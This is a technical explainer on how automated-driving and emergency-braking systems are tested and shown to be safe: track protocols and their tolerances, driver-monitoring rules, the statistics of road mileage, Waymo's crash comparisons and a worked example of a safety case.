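4. The measured part begins 5 seconds before the car would reach the target, which is 111 metres away at 80 km/h. From here the speed must stay within 1.6 km/h of the chosen value, and the car within 0.3 metres of its planned line.
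5. The car warns the driver. The accelerator comes up within half a second, and nobody touches the brake.
6. The run ends when the car stops or touches the target. Any contact is a failure.

Human drivers struggle to repeat a test run precisely, so laboratories use robots to work the steering wheel and pedals. In *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles*, Knauss, Schröder and colleagues (2017) asked 26 practitioners and researchers how they tested automated vehicles. Manufacturers kept track tests to a minimum because of the cost, and first checked in simulation that a function worked.

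The US rule sets ranges, and the tester can choose any value within them.

| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car, no driver braking | Speed of the tested car, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| 12–40 m ahead at the same speed, then braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the last column, the driver or robot presses the brake about one second after the warning, to represent people who react but brake too gently.

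Emergency braking for pedestrians has to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. For tests in the dark, the track may have no more than 0.2 lux of light, and the laboratory tests low and high beams separately. The laboratory also checks for needless braking by driving the car over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines 21 types of collision with cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. The laboratory also plans the overlap, the point on the car's front that would strike the target if the car did not brake. A pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h in front of a car 1.8 metres wide is in its path for 0.65 seconds before reaching the middle of the front, but for only 0.32 seconds before reaching the 25% point. A system that waits until the pedestrian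 is in the car's path therefore has half as long to react when the overlap is 25%.

Results from the Euro NCAP and US tests are not directly comparable because the tests define the start of braking differently. Euro NCAP finds when deceleration passes 3 m/s², then counts braking from the earlier point when it first crossed 1 m/s². The US rule uses 0.15 g, or about 1.5 m/s². Manufacturers may watch Euro NCAP's preparations and ask for corrections, but they may not change any setting that affects the result. Anyone who interferes again after a warning must leave the site.

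### The disputed US deadline

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued FMVSS 127, its automatic emergency braking rule for light vehicles, in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report the agency's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Manufacturers asked for changes. In its reply, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, but rejected other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, then challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. As of April 2026, the case had been on hold for more than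 a year.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for automatic emergency braking by two years, to September 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal, which is open for public comment for 60 days after publication. The agency says that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

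The head of the manufacturers' alliance had said that the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without improving safety much. The point about frustration has some basis in physics. To avoid touching a stationary car from 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit. A driver can swerve later, because moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. Above roughly 50 km/h, the system therefore has to brake while an alert driver could still steer around the obstacle and may be about to do so.

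At 40 km/h, a driver can still brake in time after it is too late to swerve, so the objection is weak in slow city traffic. At higher speeds, the main question is how often the system would brake for drivers who had the situation under control. A test with a steel plate can't measure that, and the agency is now asking for data on false braking.

### A few centimetres near the limit

Berger and colleagues, several of them at Volkswagen, used simulation to find out how much results can differ between test runs that all follow the protocol. Euro NCAP's 2013 protocol allowed the car to travel up to 1 km/h above the test speed and stray up to 10 centimetres to either side of its line. The researchers had a simulated car approach a stationary one at a nominal 25 km/h, with a braking algorithm that they treated as a black box. They varied the speed within the tolerance and made the car either drive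 straight or weave by up to 10 centimetres, starting to the left or to the right. The results were the same whichever side the weaving started on.

| Approach | Distance to the target when braking was triggered, driving straight | The same, weaving |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 25.0 km/h | 9.28 m | 8.72 m |
| Steady 25.4 km/h | 9.08 m | 9.36 m |
| Steady 25.8 km/h | 9.14 m | 9.43 m |
| Speeding up gently towards 25.4 km/h | 9.23 m | 9.53 m |
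| Speeding up gently towards 25.8 km/h | 9.93 m | 9.38 m |

The researchers calculated what happened next by assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds and then braking at 3.5 m/s². At 25 km/h, or 6.94 m/s, the car covers 2.08 metres during the delay and 6.89 metres while braking, so it needs 8.97 metres. Driving straight, it has 9.28 metres and stops 31 centimetres short of the target. Weaving, it has only 8.72 metres, 25 centimetres too few. Its impact speed is

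√(2 × deceleration × missing distance) = √(2 × 3.5 × 0.25) ≈ 1.33 m/s,

or 4.8 km/h. A sideways movement of 10 centimetres, which the protocol allowed, thus turned an avoided collision into a collision.

A small change in speed can do the same. If the car travels at 26 km/h, the highest speed allowed, and still starts braking at 9.28 metres, it hits the target at about 5.5 km/h. If the system instead triggers at a fixed time before impact, the triggering distance grows with the speed to 9.65 metres, and the car stops 3 centimetres short.

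The algorithm should have reacted at a greater distance when the car was faster, but at a steady 25.4 km/h it reacted 20 centimetres later than at 25.0 km/h. Weaving also had inconsistent effects, delaying the braking at 25.0 km/h but bringing it forward at the two higher speeds. Berger and colleagues could not explain these results without the supplier's help, which is a good reason to run such a simulation before booking a track.

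The square root in the formula makes results near the limit look more different than they are. At a realistic deceleration of 8 m/s², a car that needs 10 centimetres more room to stop hits the target at 4.6 km/h, while a car with 10 centimetres to spare stops before impact. A laboratory should therefore report the impact speed, the remaining gap and the point where braking began.

Speed tolerances matter more at higher speeds. FMVSS 127 allows a nominal 80 km/h run to be driven anywhere between 78.4 and 81.6 km/h. A car that brakes just in time to stop from 78.4 km/h would hit the target at 22.6 km/h if it braked at the same point from 81.6 km/h. NHTSA's proposal would also clarify the speed tolerances, and this difference is enough to justify doing so.

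These were simulations, and Berger and colleagues say that selected runs on a track need to confirm them. In a paper from the same project, Block and colleagues (2014) explain why a whole range of positions needs testing. In general software testing, one input can represent all those that lead to similar behaviour. One run is not enough for the braking test because, although the car brakes for every sideways position of the target, the position affects when it brakes, which determines whether it stops in time.

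An unreliable car's chance of passing a track test depends on how the rules count failures. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires two runs of each basic test. If one fails, the laboratory repeats it once, and the car passes with two good runs out of three. A car that fails one run in ten would pass this test 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run. The US rule allows no contact, so the same car would have a 35% chance of passing ten runs. The retest protects a manufacturer from bad luck, but it also lets a car pass with a failure rate that would be alarming on the road.

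### Reflective clothing and a closed motorway

A standard test dummy always wears the same clothes. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published tests that varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. An adult dummy crossed in the dark in front of three cars of model year 2023 travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h). The clothing included reflective strips and a reflective jacket like those road workers wear.

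The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips help human drivers see people at night, but they could prevent the Honda and the Mazda from recognising the dummy. This may be because the strips break up the outline of a body in the camera image, but a track test can't confirm that.

Three cars are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and newer software may behave differently. But the Forester's result shows that equipment already on sale could do the task, which answers the usual objection that a test is unreasonably hard. The finding is serious because road workers wear this clothing so that drivers will notice them.

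Dongchedi, a Chinese car-review platform that grew out of ByteDance, tested complete assisted-driving systems in July 2025. It closed a stretch of motorway and put 36 models through six dangerous situations once each, for a total of 216 runs. The situations included a car ahead swerving away to reveal a stationary vehicle, roadworks at night, and an imitation wild boar crossing the road. About a quarter of the runs were successful. The best models, Tesla's Model 3 and Model X, passed five of the six tests.

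Huawei's car alliance dismissed it as a "so-called test" and declined to comment further. Other critics objected that speeds and distances had differed from car to car. The simulated runs at 25 km/h show that this complaint is fair. If one car had 5 metres less than another to react to the stationary vehicle, their results are not comparable, and with a single run nobody can tell how much of the result was due to chance.

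The complaint affects the ranking more than the overall result. A car with an even chance of passing each test would pass two or fewer of the six about a third of the time, and four or more just as often, so a difference of one or two tests between models means little. Chance is a poor explanation for Tesla's lead, however, because a car with a one-in-four chance on each test would pass at least five of six less than once in 200 attempts. Small differences in distance also cannot easily explain why about three-quarters of all runs failed. All these cars were at Level 2 and relied on a human to step in, so the tests show where a driver would have had to intervene but give little evidence of how often real drivers would have done so.

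### Testing the supervision

A Level 2 car can fail to brake for a stationary lorry and still meet its specification if the driver is expected to brake. Its acceptance test therefore has to cover whether the driver is likely to be watching and whether the car leaves the driver enough time to act.

UN Regulation 171 requires the system to check both the driver's hands and the direction of the driver's gaze or head. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The original text of 2024 sets the latest moments for each response at speeds above 10 km/h. A driver who looks away from the road and ignores every warning would get:

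| Time since looking away, at the latest | Response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal | 181 m |
| 8 s | A more intense warning, always with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | An instruction to take over at once | 469 m |
| 18 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

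The hands-on warning may come after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching. If a driver repeatedly forces the car to stop itself, the system must stay unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

These generous limits legally allow a driver to look away for almost 5 seconds at a time without any warning, and looking back for as little as 0.2 seconds may count as paying attention again. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, but lets them choose the method. A tester should therefore try a pattern such as 4 seconds on a phone and half a second on the road, repeated for several minutes. Tests should also include drivers of different heights, with sunglasses, with a cap pulled low, and with a phone held just below the windscreen, because a camera that tracks one person's eyes well may lose another's.

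According to the regulation, current monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A track test can't detect this either, because a driver who knows a test is coming is unusually alert. Researchers have to measure this inattention, usually in a driving simulator, with ordinary drivers who don't know when something will go wrong.

Takeovers need tests of their own. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 130 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. If the steering support ends suddenly and the car runs straight on, it reaches the edge of the lane after

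√(2 × 1,000 × 0.85)/36.1 ≈ 1.14 seconds,

where 0.85 metres is the space between the car and the lane marking. The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 takes 1.15 seconds to perceive a risk and start braking, so even that driver would respond too late. UNECE accordingly requires the system to reduce its support gradually where this is safe, and to stay controllable when it fails or reaches its limits. One of the track tests takes the car around a bend that demands more steering than the manufacturer says the system can provide, which shows what the driver would have to deal with.

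The authority also tests how the car responds to other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and tests it on public roads. Much of the assessment of warnings and foreseeable misuse may consist of auditing the manufacturer's documents. This is a weakness, because documents can describe when a warning sounds but can't show whether people respond to it.

Euro NCAP's 2024 consumer-test protocol for assisted driving also gives points for how well manufacturers explain the system in advertising and handbooks, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. Approval tests tend to neglect these explanations, which matter because a driver who believes the car drives itself will supervise it badly, even if the car brakes well.

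### Cars tuned to the test

A published test is fair to manufacturers and easy for another laboratory to repeat. Engineers also know exactly what to optimise. Berger and colleagues write that one of the two goals of series development at the time was for systems to react as quickly as possible in consumer test scenarios. Optimising for these tests has clearly improved safety where they resemble common crashes. But a network trained on many images of the standard dummy may recognise the dummy better than it recognises people.

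Euro NCAP tries to counter this with layers of tests in its current protocol. The "standard range" contains the basic tests, and the "extended range" varies the speeds and the overlap. A "robustness layer" then adds complications found on real streets. Manufacturers state how their cars will perform, and the laboratory checks their claims. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists these complications. In one, the pedestrian walks past a dustbin or a row of bollards before entering the road. In others, a dark SUV is parked behind the pedestrian, or an oncoming car shines its headlights at the camera at night.

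Some small variations matter a great deal. In one test, the pedestrian normally starts 4 metres from the point of impact, and the variation moves the start 25% closer. At a steady 5 km/h, this shortens the walk from 2.9 to 2.2 seconds, so a system that must track a moving person for a long time before it reacts will brake later.

The list is also public, so a manufacturer can prepare for the dustbin as it did for the dummy. Preparing for a whole list is harder than preparing for a single scene, and a car that handles every item is probably better on the road, but the reflective jacket shows how easily a list can omit something important.

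Manufacturers find it harder to tune a system to a test when the tester can choose from a wide range of conditions. The US rule lets a tester choose a speed such as 63 or 71.5 km/h without telling the manufacturer beforehand. Under UN Regulation 171, the manufacturer declares the limits of its system and the authority chooses the combinations to test. Euro NCAP has also begun to check the accuracy of speed-limit displays on real roads, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026), and manufacturers cannot prepare for every road sign in Europe.

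Unannounced variations can still miss a weakness. If it affects 5% of the permitted range, ten runs at randomly chosen points have only a 40% chance of finding it. Few laboratories can do the 60 or so runs per scenario needed to make finding it likely, so they should use simulation to choose where to test and keep some runs random in case the simulation is wrong.

Random tests also make cars harder to compare, since one may be given easier conditions than another. A laboratory can avoid most of this by drawing the values after the manufacturers deliver their cars, using the same values for every car in that round, and publishing them afterwards with the measured speeds and positions. Manufacturers could then repeat any run they disputed, and the next round would use new values.

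## What miles on public roads can prove

Nobody controls what happens on public roads the way a laboratory does on a test track, so a fleet's crash record there is the most direct evidence of how often its cars hurt people. But the worst crashes are rare. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet can therefore drive for years without producing much evidence about deaths.

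### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has a constant rate r of some event per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r or higher with confidence C, an assessor needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would have at most a 1 − C chance of completing it without an event:

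e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/r.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The fleet therefore has to drive three times the average distance between events, and have none.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would take six weeks, but that means putting 10,000 cars on the road before anyone knows whether they are safe.

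The 95% means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% probability of being safer than human drivers. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still easily fail. If it were twice as safe, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of passing. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

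### After a death, and for a claim of improvement

A fleet that has had one death can still support the claim, but it needs more miles. If the expected number of deaths is m, the chance of at most one is (1 + m)e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. The fleet then needs 4.74/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 435 million miles. With two deaths, it needs 578 million.

The company should choose its plan before it starts. Suppose it aims for 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs and it extends the test to 435 million. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again.

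Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for three kinds of event, all at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
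| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − λ))²,

where h is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate, here 0.8h. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the car an 80% chance of passing if it really is 20% better. Without the second number the answer for deaths drops to 5 billion miles, but then the better car passes only half the time. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

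Large improvements are much easier to show. A car that cuts deaths by 80% has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in 578 million miles. A big commercial fleet could drive that far, though a test programme before release could not.

All these distances are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed, but many crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

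### Cheaper evidence and what it assumes

Counting injuries instead of deaths cuts the miles needed by a factor of about 70, because injuries are about 70 times as common. This assumes that deaths fall along with injuries, which they might not. Suppose a car causes 82% fewer injuries than human drivers, but one in 13 of those injuries is fatal, compared with one in 71 for human drivers. The car would kill about as many people per mile as human drivers do. This could happen if the software handled everyday conflicts very well but occasionally failed to brake at high speed.

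Bayesian methods let an assessor include evidence from before the road test, such as simulation results or checks on a simple backup braking system. They normally need a complete probability distribution for the unknown death rate, and when the fleet has had few or no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the distribution the assessor picks. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a conservative version that needs less information. The assessor gives a probability θ that the car meets an ambitious goal ε, such as a hundredth of the human death rate. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that probability is least favourable to the safety claim.

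If there are no deaths, the least favourable distribution puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. The odds that the car is good start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n) over n miles. A 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

With p at the human death rate, this gives:

| Belief before the road test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
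|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows a drawback of the method. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no further evidence from driving, so the safety argument depends on the reasons for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could be based on safety subsystems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. For a large neural network with no such backup, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement would be hard to justify.

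A single death also cancels this reduction in required miles. With a 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal, the formula then requires about 1.56 billion miles instead of 69 million. This is because cars that meet the goal may be nearly perfect and almost never be in a fatal crash, in which case one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

Near misses, such as emergency braking or passing very close to a cyclist, are even more frequent, and they are excellent for finding faults before anyone gets hurt. But to estimate a crash rate from them, a team has to know how many near misses occur per crash, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software that reacts faster and makes different mistakes. If the team assumes 300 near misses per crash and the true number is 100, its estimate will be a third of the true crash rate, and counting more near misses won't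 correct the error. Rare-event simulation carries a similar risk because its estimates depend on the traffic model.

### Interventions per mile

Test fleets with a human operator on board also produce a rate of "disengagements" per mile, which are interventions in which control passes from the software to the human. California requires companies to report disengagements and publishes the records. People like to rank companies by this rate because it looks like a safety measure and falls steadily as fleets improve.

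A ranking of fleets by how often their operators take over can easily be wrong. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles. In the first, operators take over 100 times, 95 of them out of caution, and prevent five collisions. In the second, they take over ten times and prevent ten collisions. The second fleet has a tenth as many takeovers but twice as many dangerous failures. A company that wants a lower takeover rate can tell its operators to wait longer before taking over, or move its cars to quieter streets.

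The count also omits dangers that the operator missed. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down, so if the woman had stepped back just in time, the software's failure might not have led to a recorded intervention. Zhao and colleagues add that better software probably makes operators less alert and more trusting, so interventions can fall partly because supervision gets worse.

Extrapolating a trend over many software versions also gives little evidence about the newest one, which may have introduced a new fault. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, and found such forecasts useful for planning tests. But a new fault becomes apparent only when failures start to occur sooner than the model predicted.

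Developers can learn more from interventions by simulating what would have happened if the human had not taken over, and counting only the cases that end in a collision. This removes most of the cautious takeovers. It still misses dangers that nobody noticed, and the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has driven far enough without human drivers to compare injuries directly. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

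| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Injury crashes were 93% lower with pedestrians, 86% lower with cyclists and 82% lower with motorcyclists. These figures include crashes that other people caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

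The human benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to analyse yet. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that American drivers do not report to the police.

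Waymo calculates crash rates by dividing the number of crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, by the miles driven. When two human drivers collide, the official mileage includes both cars, so both have to count as crashed. The national figures for 2022 are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure makes the human rate look about 40% lower than it is.

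Chance is a minor source of doubt about the injury result. If the human rate is exact, 180 crashes against 1,020 expected gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% fewer. For serious injuries the interval is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it depends on three crashes. The human benchmark is much less certain than these intervals suggest, as the results for each area show:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
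|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate hardly varies between cities, but the benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The 90% figure for San Francisco therefore largely reflects how often people crash there, or how often the police record crashes.

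The improvement also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169, or only 48% fewer. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, the Waymo is probably the car in front, which can do little to avoid being hit.

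### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. A rough check supports that. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in four of these urban areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

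Waymo's cars were in at most three fatal crashes, because its three crashes with serious injuries include any fatal ones, unless a police report is still missing. That is at most half the human figure. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so the record does not yet establish that Waymo's cars reduce deaths.

The company also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths in the kinds of crashes human drivers have. The simulations can't reveal deaths from mistakes that only software makes, because they reproduce only crashes that happened to human drivers.

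### The objections to Waymo's figures

The correction for unreported crashes is easy to question because it relies on a national estimate and raises the human crash rate. Without it, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't include this correction.

Teoh and colleagues instead read the crash reports that American law requires from operators of automated vehicles, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Three researchers coded the reports, and at least two had to agree on each decision. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, only 22% met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 68% fewer than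 human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

The judgements are subjective, but they don't rely on Waymo's assumptions about what people fail to report. The study also shows how uncertain estimates from small counts are. Its estimate for crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes, was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

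A better objection is that Waymo's cars drive easier routes than human drivers do. Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Quartz also says the human drivers travelled "identical routes", which overstates the match. Waymo weights the benchmark by area, but it has no data to match the time of day, and none of its five areas gets much snow.

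The human crash rate depends heavily on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. By their count, Waymo's cars still had 76% fewer injury crashes. A deliberately harsh comparison sets the rate of all injury crashes in Waymo's latest analysis, 0.67 per million miles, against the IIHS rate for human drivers in all areas, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The finding that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes is therefore solid on the streets where they drove, but the exact figure of 82% depends on the benchmark.

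These findings do not apply to freeways, because the comparison does not include them. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company's very good record on city streets did not predict those incidents.

Waymo also leaves out any crash in which nothing touches its car, even if the car provoked it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which then fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo argues that police records treat human drivers the same way, which is fair as long as its cars don't surprise other drivers more often than people do.

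Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, about half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Empty cars account for some of the drop in injuries, but airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened also fell, by 82%.

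Waymo employees wrote most of the detailed studies, and the company chose the benchmark. But the law requires the crash reports, anyone can download the data, and journals have reviewed the method. Insurance claims are consistent with the studies' findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on that study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

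The mileage is the one number outsiders can't check, and Teoh and colleagues had to take it from Waymo as well. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to erase the 82% difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reduction at junctions, but the mix of crash types can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

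Teoh and colleagues caution that a car is not "safe" just because it does better than the average human driver, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it does not use its crash record to decide whether a version is safe enough. The record is evidence about whether the cars have a positive risk balance, meaning that they cause less harm than human drivers, but only for the places and years it covers.

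### Software that changes during the count

The 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software, so the result is an average across versions rather than a measure of any one of them. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that its results have been stable. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in its analysis of 170 million miles, and it was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. The last 100 million miles must therefore have gone about as well as the earlier ones, unless a change in the mix of cities hid a difference.

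A bad update can leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks before anyone withdrew it. At 4 million miles a week, it would cause about five extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%. Even an analyst who looked only at those two weeks would have just a 63% chance, approximately, of finding a statistically significant rise.

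Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new software version must drive when the old version already has a safe record. In their example, the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to show a human-level death rate given a strong prior belief. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed in total. The same figures apply when a company takes unchanged software to a new city.

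## Making the release decision and getting approval

Shortly before a release, a developer may have millions of simulated runs, a few hundred track runs, some test mileage and a list of known faults. Averaging these into one score makes no sense, because the average can hide a serious weakness. A car that passes 99% of its junction tests and 60% of its tests with cyclists would average 79.5%, but it shouldn't drive near cyclists. Someone has to decide what each result shows, whether the results cover everything that matters, and what to do about the gaps.

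The evidence a developer needs depends on how the requirement is worded. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) shows this with UN Regulation No. 157. The regulation sets a minimum following distance, which a developer can test case by case. The safety case then needs a table of every test with its result and limit, and an explanation of how the team chose the tests. The regulation also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A table of results isn't enough to show compliance with this rule, so the developer has to argue from traffic statistics which collisions are foreseeable, and then show which of them a competent driver could prevent. A softer requirement is that the car should aim for a stable position in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. Here the developer describes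 how the car behaves, and the authority reads the test reports and repeats a few of the tests.

A safety case joins these pieces. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, says a safety case report for low-speed automated vehicles should contain evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests, and the way the company manages safety. It should also contain a safety argument explaining why this evidence is complete enough to support the claim.

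### A small safety case

Suppose the developer of a city robotaxi makes the following claim. In daylight on dry streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out at least 25 metres ahead. The argument has three steps (all figures are invented):

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What it shows at 95% confidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians step out as real ones do | 3,000 encounters that the fleet recorded in the city | No single figure | People behave the same in other districts and seasons |
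| The car stops in simulation | 10,000 runs with the frequencies of the recordings; 2 failures | Fewer than 0.063% of runs fail | The 10,000 runs include the dangerous variants |
| A car that passes in simulation also passes in reality | 60 simulated passes, picked at random and repeated on a track; all passed | Fewer than 5% of passes are false | A dummy looks like a person to the sensors |

The two limits add up to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times what the claim allows. Nearly all of that comes from the 60 track runs, so another million simulated runs would barely reduce it. To support the claim, the team would need about 10,000 track runs without a failure, which would lower the limit on false passes to 0.03%.

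A cheaper option is an emergency brake with its own radar and software. If it stops the car in all 200 track runs, its failure rate is below 1.5%. If the two systems fail independently, the car fails to stop in at most about 0.08% of encounters (5.1% × 1.5%), so the claim holds.

As with BMW's sensor channels, the argument now depends on the two systems failing independently. If a shared cause, such as a fault in the brakes they both use, defeats both systems in one of every 500 encounters, the failure rate is at least 0.2% and the claim is false. An assessor should therefore check how the backup performs in the situations that defeat the main system, starting with the two simulated failures. Confidence also falls as the argument relies on more limits. Three limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with only about 85%.

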